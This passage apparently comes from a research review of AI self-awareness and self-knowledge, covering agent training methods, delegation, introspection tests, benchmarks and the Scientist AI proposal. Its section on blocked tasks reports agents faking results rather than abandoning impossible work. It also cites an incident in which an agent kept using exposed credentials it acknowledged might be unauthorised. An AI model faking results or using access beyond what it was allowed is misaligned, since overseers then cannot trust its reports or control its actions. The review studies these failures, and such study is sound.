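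Qiao and colleagues tested KnowSelf in two simulated environments. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. WebShop has 200 shopping requests, scored by how closely the purchase matches the request. The scores below, out of 100, are for agents built on Llama (8 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion).

| Method | Steps with outside knowledge | ALFWorld, Llama | ALFWorld, Gemma | WebShop, Llama | WebShop, Gemma |
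|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion (prompting, up to five attempts) | None | 51.5 | 17.2 | 60.6 | 21.6 |
| ETO (trained on successes and failures) | None | 78.4 | 71.6 | 63.9 | 61.8 |
| KnowAgent (trained) | All | 75.4 | 73.9 | 61.8 | 60.1 |
| KnowSelf | 15–26% | 84.3 | 79.9 | 67.1 | 63.7 |

KnowSelf has a small lead over other trained agents. On ALFWorld, the Llama agent completed 113 tasks with KnowSelf and 105 with ETO. Using rules selectively helped. Agents that received a rule at every step did worse than KnowSelf, which used rules on fewer than half of its steps.

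Qiao and colleagues also trained agents on the same correct records without any markers, which nearly controls for the amount of training on the task. These agents did worse than KnowSelf. Part of KnowSelf's advantage came from outside help, since GPT-4o wrote the rules and DeepSeek-V3 chose among them. But a version with only reflection did better than one with only rules, so outside help can't explain the whole gain.

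The training method mattered as much as the labels. After the first stage alone, the Llama agent scored 79.9 on ALFWorld, about the same as ETO. The second stage raised the score to 84.3, while a simpler version of it lowered the score to 75.4. It is hard to attribute a six-point lead to self-awareness when changing the training formula can move the score by about nine points.

A test on new task types gives better evidence that the agents learned more than a routine. Agents trained on three easy types of household task attempted three harder types. ETO completed about 6% of the tasks of one type and none of the others, and KnowAgent completed none. KnowSelf did better than Reflexion, the best prompted method, on all three.

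KnowSelf also provides rare evidence about how the amount of self-awareness training affects performance. Performance rose steadily as Qiao and colleagues added more marked examples, as expected if self-awareness helps by degrees. They then kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of marked examples in it. Below about 40%, performance fluctuated or fell as the share grew, and they speculate that some self-awareness emerges only above that level. This would be a threshold in the training mix, which isn't the same as a threshold in self-knowledge, since a small share of unfamiliar markers may have confused the models.

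### Learning which problems to hand over

A higher final score could come from better self-knowledge or from better actions. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured the two separately. Before answering a maths or science question, a model had to choose between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. The researchers also had the model attempt each question five times. Solving counted as the right choice if the model succeeded at least once on a maths question, or at least three times on a multiple-choice science question, where it could guess the answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for making the right choice, but not for solving questions.

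In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the quality of these choices on maths rose from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its ability to solve the problems barely changed, ending at 100.7% of its original level. Across the six models tested, this figure averaged 100.8% in maths and 102% in science, so the models did not become noticeably better at solving problems alone. This is close to the ideal experiment, because the models' knowledge of their limits rose sharply while almost everything else stayed the same.

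The models did become more useful as part of a larger system. Qwen3-4B answered 69% of a set of maths questions correctly on its own, and a model almost sixty times larger answered 86%. When Qwen3-4B chose which questions to pass to the larger model, the pair answered 80% correctly. Passing on the same number at random gave 72%, so Qwen3-4B's choices added eight percentage points.

Self-assessment can also improve a model indirectly by guiding what it learns next, which is the planning role that Liu and van der Schaar describe. Yang and colleagues selected medical questions that the model would probably delegate, leaving out extreme cases, and trained Qwen3-4B on them. It then scored 56–57% on a medical test, compared with 43–44% after training on random samples of the same size and 48% after training on all 50,000 available questions. In a smaller model, the selected questions worked about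 as well as random ones.

A model could do all this by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. To check, Yang and colleagues compared the models' choices on 722 coding problems with the success rates of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The choices correlated with each model's own success when OLMoE's was held constant (partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32), but only weakly with OLMoE's success when the model's own was held constant (0.04 to 0.09). Some of the knowledge is therefore specific to the model, but most of the useful knowledge here was about how hard the problems are in general. A simple rule that delegated the same number of problems as the trained model, choosing those OLMoE failed most often, achieved roughly three quarters of the trained model's improvement over attempting everything.

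Some ways of teaching a model about its limits can also reduce its abilities. When Yang and colleagues trained models to imitate the correct choices, the models on average kept only a third of their original ability in maths and a fifth in science. As one model lost ability, its choices increasingly matched the abilities it had before this training.

### Recognising a limit and acting on it

These gains appear only if a system acts on what it knows, and agents often fail to. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured agents' judgement separately from their behaviour. Researchers first asked agents whether a task needed an outside tool, without letting them attempt it, and then observed what they did when free to act. All the models showed much weaker self-awareness on tasks they could do without tools.

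Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, measured in detail the gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. They took feasible tasks from a command-line benchmark and a retail customer service benchmark, and made blocked versions of them. In one command-line task, the agent is told to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Other tasks have contradictory requirements, or traps that the agent can discover only after starting. To meet the strict standard, the agent must identify the blocker, avoid faking a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason.

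GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 of 64 command-line tasks but met the strict standard in only 26. In the other 28 tasks where it identified the blocker, it faked a result, gave the wrong reason or never formally gave up. Chen and colleagues cite a similar real case from OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

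To get credit, the agent itself must also abandon the task. In one trial, the surrounding software automatically wrote the abandonment notice in 53 of the 64 tasks, and the agent got no credit because it had written none of them. This rule makes sense for measuring the agent, but the trial shows that ordinary software can supply much of the behaviour without any self-awareness in the model.

#### Changing the software around the agent

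Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap without retraining the model, by changing only the agent's harness, the surrounding software that supplies its prompts, checks and stopping rules. GPT-5.5 proposed three revisions in each of eight rounds, and the best-scoring version went forward. One search, which scored versions only on correct handling of blocked tasks, raised the number of command-line tasks that met the strict standard from 29 to 60 out of 64. The number of blockers the agent recognised also rose, from 43 to 62, so the new harness improved recognition as well as behaviour.

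A second search also gave credit for completing feasible tasks. Strict successes rose from 34 to 49 out of 64, and completed feasible tasks rose from 24 to 31 out of 43. The first successful revision in this search rewrote the main prompt, added a feasibility check before the agent finished, and removed a self-checking step.

All these gains are on the tasks that Chen and colleagues used to choose the software. The agents did much less well on new retail tasks:

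| Harness | Blocked tasks meeting the strict standard | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Chosen for blocked tasks only | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Chosen for both kinds of task | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

The agent attempted each task only once, so the two extra successes in the last row could easily be chance. No version handled any of the 11 new traps. With the harness chosen for blocked tasks, the agent completed half as many feasible tasks. It never wrongly abandoned a feasible task in this set, so the drop was not due to excess caution.

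Chen and colleagues have no full results on new blocked tasks for the command-line benchmark. On 45 feasible tasks that were not used in the search, the agent completed 56% with the harness chosen for blocked tasks and 64% with the one chosen for both blocked and feasible tasks. Seventeen of these tasks came from an independent set, and on those even the second harness averaged slightly below the version it started from, 59% against 65%.

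Agents that judged feasibility better did not always perform better. Chen and colleagues separately asked the agent how likely it was that each new retail task was feasible. With the original harness, the agent gave a random feasible task a higher probability than a random blocked one 63% of the time. The two revised harnesses raised this to 86% and 83%, but the agent completed 9 feasible tasks with the first and 19 with the second. Extra self-knowledge therefore helps only if the rest of the system uses it well, which qualifies the gradual view.

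Like *AgentAbstain*, this experiment in large part measures knowledge of the world, since an agent can discover that six records never existed without any self-knowledge. It also measures whether the agent's judgement controls its behaviour, and only this part concerns the agent itself.

Training may help models ask for information they lack. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents face tasks with missing or ambiguous requirements and can ask a person about them. Researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered what was missing. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over to other domains. Because these gains depend partly on the answers the model receives, they are stronger evidence that it got better at using help than that it got better at solving problems alone.

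### Comparing self-awareness training with task training

Training a model to assess itself also gives it more practice with the problems, so a fair test compares that model with one given the same amount of training on the task alone. KnowSelf includes a version of this comparison. Yang and colleagues make the comparison only for choosing training data, and in their delegation experiment they compare against random delegation. Chen and colleagues trained no model. The closest equivalent in their case would be a search for software in which only completing feasible tasks is rewarded, and they didn't run one.

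Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, made the comparison directly. They trained Qwen3 models on maths problems with GRPO, a standard method in which a model attempts a problem several times and learns from the attempts that beat the group's average. In their own version, MAPR, the model also predicted what share of its attempts would succeed, how long a correct answer would be and which mathematical ideas would be useful. It earned rewards when these predictions matched its actual attempts. For the success rate, the reward was

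0.01^|p − p̂|

where p is the real share of successes and p̂ is the predicted share. A prediction that is off by 15 percentage points earns half the full reward.

Across six sets of maths problems, MAPR raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 49.5% in a model with 4 billion parameters, from 51.2% to 55.7% in one with 8 billion, and from 56.8% to 60.6% in one with 14 billion. It still outperformed the ordinary method when both had the same training time. A variant used the predictions to skip problems that looked trivial or hopeless and to cut off attempts that ran too long. It matched the ordinary method's performance in about four fifths of the time.

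This is the best evidence here that training a form of self-awareness can make a model better at solving problems alone. However, the gain shrank as the models grew, so it may not persist in models as large as the leading ones. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from self-knowledge, because predicting which ideas will solve a problem mostly requires knowledge of mathematics. Kim and colleagues gave some of MAPR's predicted ideas as hints to the 8-billion-parameter model that had trained only on the task. Its average rose from 51.2% to 54.1%, which closes nearly two thirds of the gap. They had picked ideas that appeared more often in correct answers, so the hints were better than a model could expect to produce for itself. Even so, a model that never learned to predict itself can get a large part of the benefit.

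Training a model to check its own answers can also make it better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that this training matched ordinary task training on several benchmarks, while training a model to solve problems did not make it better at checking. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model that practised revising its work using its own feedback outscored one that had trained on the tasks alone until it stopped improving. A related version, which used feedback from a trained checker, raised success on first attempts at the hardest problems from 10.7% to 14.7%, before any checking took place.

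Equal training on the task therefore doesn't always work as well. But finding a mistake in a proof takes the same skill whoever wrote it, so better checking need not mean better self-awareness. Good self-assessment scores aren't conclusive either. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *LADDER* that models could accurately repeat information they were given about their performance but struggled to form reliable judgements from experience. They also found that assessments that looked accurate did not necessarily predict later results.

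A more decisive experiment would train one model to predict its own success rates and answer lengths, and train an identical model to predict those of a different model on the same problems. If both improved equally, the benefit would come from thinking about difficulty and method. If the first improved more, the extra gain would come from self-knowledge. Researchers can also steer a model's tendency to reflect up or down without retraining it, although this has its own problems of interpretation.

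## The view that capability comes first or needs no self-awareness

Self-awareness could increase with capability without contributing to it. Larger and better-trained models do better on almost every test, so we should expect the same on tests about themselves, whether or not self-knowledge helps them with anything else. A related view holds that engineers can build highly capable systems with no self-model at all. Evidence for one view doesn't automatically support the other, because a capacity that starts as a by-product of capability can become useful later.

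### Scores that rise together

Much of the early evidence comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of over 13,000 questions that *Me, Myself, and AI* introduced in 2024. The questions test abilities such as whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour and tell an internal test from ordinary use. Miller and Rajakumar (2024), in *AIs are becoming more self-aware. Here's why that matters*, reported that scores on a shortened version rose by about 15 percentage points in roughly a year. They call self-awareness "a foundational capability that enables many other downstream capabilities". The trend fits equally well with the view that general capability produces self-awareness, since the models were also improving at other tasks that year.

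*Me, Myself, and AI* found that general knowledge only partly predicted how 16 models scored on its situational awareness dataset. Chat models scored higher on the dataset than the base models they were built from, but no higher on tests of general knowledge. Training a model to act as an assistant can therefore raise its situational awareness without making it more knowledgeable, so this kind of self-awareness doesn't simply follow from general ability.

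*AwarenessBench* is much broader, testing 18 models on 14,381 items. The items cover 15 functions, which are grouped into the four kinds of awareness from the 2025 review.

| Kind of awareness | What the tests ask of a model |
|---|---|
| Metacognition | List the facts it used to solve a problem; state its confidence; rate its own thinking on a human questionnaire |
| Self-awareness | Judge whether it can answer a question; know what an AI can't do; recognise its own writing; describe its preferences consistently |
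| Social awareness | Infer what others believe; grasp implied meanings; know cultural norms; read social cues |
| Situational awareness | Infer causes; recognise misuse; plan; tell training, testing and ordinary use apart |

Each kind counts for a quarter of the total score, which runs from 0 to 100. Totals ranged from 45.8 to 66.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.2 and GPT-5 Thinking with 63.6, while smaller or older models such as Qwen3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku generally scored near the bottom. The capability-first view predicts this pattern. The newest of these models dates from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of where the leading models stand now.

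Thirty-six people took a 153-question version. On these questions, the models scored between 42.3 and 66.8, with a median of 57.9. Engineers averaged 66.7, about the same as the best model, while PhD students averaged 65.8 and high-school students 62.7. The median model was furthest behind in self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring human group scored 50.6% higher. But the human self-awareness score combined only two functions, and the researchers gave every participant full marks on one of them, recognising one's own writing, because three people in a pilot study had made no mistakes.

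*AwarenessBench* concludes that awareness is distinct from general ability. Its main example is that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have awareness scores 24.2 points apart despite nearly equal Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The 24.2 figure can't be right, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.2 and no model scored below 45.8, so the gap can be at most 18.4. A table of individual scores, apparently limited to the 11 functions on which people were also tested, gives 61.2 and 44.2, a gap of 17.

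Even 17 points is a large difference. But Elo ratings measure which answers people prefer, and two models with equally popular answers can differ widely in reasoning. In the same table, the two models were only four points apart on metacognition, but DeepSeek-R1 led by 69.9 to 47.4 on situational awareness. Two of the three functions counted as situational awareness are planning and causal inference.

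#### The two functions that fall

Scores on two functions fell as total scores rose, which seems to contradict the idea that better models score higher on everything. One of the two is monitoring one's own reasoning. *AwarenessBench* tests this by giving the model a problem padded with irrelevant facts and, after the model solves it, asking for a list of exactly the facts it needed. It scores these lists only for problems that the model solved correctly, so it probably grades weaker models mostly on the easier problems. This difference in difficulty could explain the decline.

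The other decline is in the stability of a model's self-image. Researchers asked each model 52 questions, such as its favourite flavour of ice cream, ten times each in separate sessions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1 on a question, and one that splits evenly between two answers scores 0.5. A model that has never eaten ice cream has no obvious reason to name the same flavour every time, so a low score needn't mean that it knows little about itself. Neither decline weakens the capability-first view much.

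### Capability built into the awareness score

A test that counts capability as awareness can't show that awareness follows capability. *AwarenessBench* treats planning and causal reasoning as forms of situational awareness. Its planning questions ask which sequence of moves will rearrange a stack of blocks, a standard reasoning test that has nothing to do with the model itself. Planning scores ranged from 25, about chance, to 98. Planning makes up a sixteenth of the total score, so this range alone can account for up to 4.6 points, more than a fifth of the gap between the top and bottom models. Only eight of the benchmark's 15 functions clearly concern the model itself, and they make up 56% of the total.

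Ability also affects some of the scores that do concern the model itself. To test whether a model knows its limits, the researchers have it answer a hard question and then, in a separate conversation, say whether it can answer that question. The model gets credit if it says "yes" and its answer was right, or "no" and its answer was wrong. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and always says "yes" scores 80 without knowing anything about its limits. A weaker model that answers 40% correctly, and is right about whether it can answer three quarters of the time, scores only 75.

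More reasoning doesn't always raise the score, however. On the 11 functions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.1 when it reasoned at length before answering and 50.9 when it didn't. With the longer reasoning, its metacognition score rose from 41 to 47, but its self-awareness score fell from 66 to 56. DeepSeek-R1, which comes from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 but has had far more training in reasoning, scored 61.2 to V3's 46.3. These are single comparisons with conflicting results.

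### Holding scale fixed

Scale, the amount of computing and data used to train a model, is the most obvious confounder of the relationship between awareness and capability. *AwarenessBench* doesn't control for scale, which would be difficult because the developers of most of the models it includes don't publish the models' sizes.

The calculation itself is simple. Suppose that, across a group of models, awareness (A) and capability (C) correlate at 0.80, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Suppose also that awareness correlates with scale (S) at 0.90, and capability with scale at 0.85. These are invented numbers. The partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between A and C when S is held fixed, is

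r(AC·S) = (r(AC) − r(AS) × r(CS)) / √( (1 − r(AS)²) × (1 − r(CS)²) )

With the numbers filled in, this becomes

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √( (1 − 0.81) × (1 − 0.7225) ) = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15

Scale alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, which leaves only 0.035 of the original 0.80 to be explained by something else. Among models of the same scale, the more aware ones would be only slightly more capable.

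A figure like this depends heavily on the correlations used to calculate it. If the two correlations with scale were 0.85 and 0.80, the result would be 0.38 rather than 0.15. With only 18 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 would run from about −0.35 to 0.59, so the data would be compatible with anything from a moderate negative link to a strong positive one. Models from the same company also share data and methods, so 18 models provide less information than 18 independent observations would.

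#### A common cause doesn't exclude an effect

Even a reliable 0.15 wouldn't show that self-awareness contributes nothing, because scale might raise capability partly by raising awareness. If the relationships in the example are linear, and if awareness affects capability but not the reverse, then each standard deviation of extra awareness adds 0.18 standard deviations of capability at a given scale. About a fifth of scale's total effect on capability would then pass through awareness. The same three correlations would also be consistent with capability producing awareness, because the formula gives the same result in either direction.

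Correlations can fail to reveal that a task requires a minimum level of self-awareness. Among licensed drivers, eyesight may hardly predict who drives well, because the licence test has already excluded people who see too poorly to drive. Similarly, if every model in a study has enough self-awareness for the tasks, having more might not help, and the correlation between self-awareness and performance would be close to zero even though the tasks require self-awareness.

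Experiments that directly change self-awareness avoid these problems. Yang and colleagues greatly improved models' judgement of their own limits while barely changing how well they solved problems. This supports the view that self-awareness and capability are separate, at least for this kind of self-awareness in small models. It also counts against the idea that self-awareness simply follows from capability. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* provides further evidence against that idea, since training a model to solve problems didn't make it better at checking answers.

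### Capable models that don't know which model they are

The Claude and OpenAI models that Variengien tested failed to identify their version, or even their tier within the family, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. This counts against the idea that capability depends on an accurate general picture of oneself, because the most capable models should then have one. The test let the models spread probability over several guesses, but it gave them no system prompt, the hidden text that normally includes a chat model's name.

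*Know Thyself?* (2025) had earlier reported similar results. Models could generally identify their own family, though not necessarily their exact identity, and were poor at recognising text they had written. They mostly attributed text to GPT and Claude models, apparently because they associated good writing with those families. Models get their own names wrong less often. In *who do llms self identify as*, about 60% of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once when asked short identity questions, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

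The models' estimates of their own ability were no better. Claude Fable 5.2 rated itself about level with Haiku 5.5 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Models revised their estimates slightly after using the web and running code, but mostly because they worked out when their training data ended and reasoned that they must be a model released after that date. A person could make the same inference about any model, so it hardly counts as learning from one's own performance.

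These results make it hard to argue that high benchmark scores require an accurate overall self-model. They are weaker evidence about introspection, but Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in language models. If he is right, the models have reached their current capabilities with little real introspection.

#### Whether this matters during a task

A model that can't identify its own version may still detect a failed step in its proof, because monitoring a task means tracking what is happening now, not recalling stable facts about what kind of system it is. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* found that recent leading models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and base decisions on it, although the ability varied with the type of knowledge and how the models were asked. Variengien's tests don't measure this kind of self-monitoring,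 so they can't show that capable models work without it.

A poor estimate of one's overall ability can still lead to bad decisions before a task begins. Suppose an agent would succeed at 90% of its easy jobs and 50% of its hard ones, in equal numbers, and can hand any job to a helper that succeeds 65% of the time. It does best by keeping the easy jobs and giving the helper the hard ones, which gets 77.5% of the jobs done. An agent that underrates itself by 30 percentage points expects to succeed at 60% and 20%, so it gives the helper everything and only 65% get done. Although it knows which jobs are harder for it, it loses 12.5 percentage points because it misjudges how it compares with the helper.

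A developer can also supply the missing fact by putting the model's name and measured success rates in its system prompt, as chat services already do with names. The agent then uses self-knowledge it didn't have to acquire. This fits the view that a system needn't develop self-awareness by itself, but not the view that facts about the system are useless to it.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers would prefer to build capable systems without much self-awareness. *AwarenessBench* advises against training models specifically to monitor their reasoning or keep a stable self-image, and suggests that it is safer to improve their other abilities without giving them a lasting self-model. The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It is meant to explain the world without acting on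 it in pursuit of goals.

The proponents of Scientist AI are mainly concerned with safety. They identify three components of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others. They think an AI needs all three to pose the gravest risks, such as escaping human control. In their design, Scientist AI keeps its intelligence but can act only by giving probabilities, and they aim to eliminate its goals.

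In this design, a world model produces causal theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct by averaging over the theories. Theories that are short and fit the data well count for more. If two equally well-supported theories put the chance that a drug causes harm at 90% and 10%, the system reports 50%.

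Bengio and colleagues specify that the system has "no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals". They argue that pursuing a goal requires a lasting internal state to track it, and that such a state may come to include beliefs about oneself. The inference machine carries no state between questions. The researchers also suggest having it answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't influence events. An election forecast, for example, can change how people vote, so a system that took its own influence into account might choose a self-fulfilling forecast.

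#### The self-knowledge that remains

Scientist AI drops situational awareness and any lasting self-model, but keeps a narrow kind of metacognition. Bengio and colleagues want the system to learn how far to trust its own outputs, which is different from estimating how uncertain the evidence is. The 50% in the drug example describes the evidence, and would be the right answer for anyone with the same data and starting assumptions. But the inference machine is a neural network that only approximates the correct average, so an estimate of how far off it might be describes the system itself.

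A more recent version relies more heavily on self-prediction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that also forecasts the effects of its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate the chance of harm with and without its release. For example, if the software allows the odds of harm to double at most, it withholds an answer that would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, because that roughly triples the odds.

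The predictor must represent its own answer as an event in the world, but that requires only a thin self-model. It could treat the answer as it would treat a newspaper article or another program's output, without recording that the answer is its own. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested" because training never rewards it for what its answers bring about. On this account, a system can have accurate beliefs about its own effects without preferring any of them. They are therefore arguing that capability doesn't require agency, which is different from arguing that it doesn't require self-knowledge.

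Neither paper establishes that such a system would match today's agents. According to the 2025 paper, researchers have tried its inference methods only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate, and have yet to show how to scale them up. The 2026 paper proves, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but it gives only requirements for one essential step, separating facts about the world from things people have merely said. Scientist AI is a reason to think that a system may be capable without much self-awareness, but it hasn't yet demonstrated this.

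Using Scientist AI for long tasks would probably bring back some of the self-knowledge that its design leaves out. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding in the result. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that adding new observations in this way could give the system situational awareness. Their later design puts any agency into separate code that people can inspect. That code would need a record of what the system had already tried and which steps had failed, so the self-knowledge would be in the software around the predictor.

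### Narrow systems that outperform people

Some AI systems already show high ability with very little self-awareness, but only in limited fields. Chess and Go programs beat the best human players, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. By 2020 its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, which no person could achieve by studying the sequence. None of these systems needs information about what it is, who is using it or whether it is being tested.

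AlphaFold and Go programs that look ahead have fragments of self-awareness in the broad functional sense. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of its predicted shape, trained to predict that part's accuracy. It can use these scores to choose among several predictions, but it doesn't need them to produce a shape. A Go program considers moves it might make later, so in a sense it predicts its own behaviour. It can do so without representing those moves as its own, because it works out its opponent's moves in the same way.

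These systems show that superhuman performance doesn't always require a substantial self-model, but they don't show that advanced general agents can do without one, because their tasks leave out most of the situations in which self-knowledge could help. A Go program has one goal, full information about the board and rules that define every legal move. It never has to decide whether Go is the right game to play, whether to ask for help or whether the job is beyond it. People made those decisions when they built the program and chose where to use it. Nayebi's point that necessity depends on the task applies here too.

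Engineers could try to avoid the need for a self-model by combining many narrow systems, each excellent at one kind of job, with a program that assigns the work. The combination might handle a wide range of jobs even though none of the narrow systems has a self-model. But the program would need information about what each system can do and how often it fails, so the combined system would contain information about itself.

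## Do tests of self-awareness measure it?

A test can't establish the minimum level of self-awareness a task requires if it measures something else, such as general knowledge or a tendency to answer yes. Tests of confidence and tests of introspection may both have this problem. They can give high scores to models with little self-awareness and low scores to models that have more than their reports show.

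### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model answers five questions and gives a confidence score for each answer. Its three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Over all five answers, the model's average confidence is 0.66 and its accuracy is 0.60, a gap of 0.06. But overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others, so researchers usually group answers with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The three answers with confidence above 0.65 average 0.80 and two are right, a gap of 0.13. The other two average 0.45 and one is right, a gap of 0.05. The weighted average is 0.10 rather than 0.06, so the result depends on how one groups the answers, especially when there are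 so few.

The Type-2 AUROC uses only the order of the confidences. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is the pair with the correct answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.7. A tied pair would count as half. If the model halved all its confidences, the AUROC would still be 5/6, but the overall calibration gap would grow from 0.06 to 0.27.

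A model can do well on both measures just by knowing which questions are hard. Suppose it gets 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones, in equal numbers, and states a confidence of 0.9 on every easy question and 0.3 on every hard one. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.81, nearly as high as in the first example. But anyone who had seen its past results on the two kinds of question could supply the same confidences without reading its answers. Within each kind, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

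Researchers can guard against this by comparing questions of similar difficulty, or by checking whether an outside predictor does equally well, as Yang and colleagues did with an unrelated model. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. The model in the last example would score 0.5 if all the questions were equally hard. AUROCs from different sets of questions therefore aren't comparable, and researchers comparing an agent before and after a lesion have to use the same tasks both times.

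### Judging confidence by behaviour

Stated confidence is also a weak measure because a model can learn from text how confident people usually sound. In work that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Ackerman looked at what models do instead of what they say about themselves. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't say how confident they are but can decline a test.

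In one of Ackerman's games, a model decides for each question whether to answer it or pass it to a teammate whose skill it has already seen. In another, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but isn't shown that answer, and must answer again. To avoid repeating the mistake, it has to work out what it would have said. Models released since early 2024 did increasingly well at both games, but their abilities were limited and depended on the context.

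The second game is harder to pass on general knowledge, although a well-read outsider could sometimes guess which wrong answer is the most tempting. In the first, a model can still gain from knowing which questions are hard. Its score also depends on both its self-knowledge and its willingness to act on it. Ackerman's *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report, traced differences in results between multiple-choice and short-answer questions partly to each model's decision threshold, meaning how confident it has to be before it answers for itself. Two models could know equally well which of their answers are shaky and still get different scores, because one keeps every question it thinks it has at least an even chance of getting right and the other keeps only those it is nearly certain about.

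### What an outsider could know

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. You know you have a headache in a way that an observer can't. A test of a model's introspection should check for a similar advantage, because a self-report that an observer could have produced from the same text doesn't show that the model drew on anything internal.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, defines a model as introspecting when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited computing could get the same information by running it.

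Song and colleagues tested models on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. It could succeed by noticing that the sentence reads strangely, so they also gave the prompt and sentence to models in separate conversations, including different models with no access to the first model's internal state. The models appeared to introspect by a looser definition but not by the stricter one.

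*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an outside observer lacks, as mixed, and contrasts two experiments. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first from records of that behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. In the other experiment, researchers asked models about their knowledge of language, for example whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

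*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which reports the second experiment, gives two reasons to discount the first. Binder's models needed special training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models introspect. A model may also predict itself better than another model can without introspecting, because the two differ in their data or in how they learn. The second experiment therefore accounted for how similar the models' internal predictions were. It is better controlled than Binder's, but it covers only knowledge of language.

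A model could also predict its behaviour by silently producing an answer and then describing it. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue that current tests often fail to separate introspection from such self-simulation or from general knowledge of the world. This distinction matters a great deal for measuring any one of these capacities separately, though it may matter little in practice, since an agent that can rehearse a task and detect its own failure has learned something useful.

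### Concept injection

Models learn to talk about inner states from text in which people describe their own. A comment on the online essay *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* argues that predicting such text trains a model in acting rather than introspection. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what is in the model's internal activity when it describes that activity, and the most direct way to know is to put something there themselves. Lindsey introduced this method in 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares it to neurosurgery.

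A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Lindsey ran the main experiment as follows:

1. He asked a model to "Tell me about" a word, such as bread, and recorded its activity at one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted its average activity for other words. What was left served as the pattern for bread.
2. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
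3. He multiplied the bread pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activity at that layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. In control trials he added nothing.
4. Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept.

Under the last requirement, the model must report the interference before the text contains any evidence of it. This excludes a model that notices it keeps talking about bread and infers that someone has interfered with it.

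Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The production models Lindsey tested gave no false positives in 100 control trials. That is a good result, though a model with a true false-positive rate of 3% would still give none in 100 trials about one time in twenty. Some variants with less training in refusal and honesty often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

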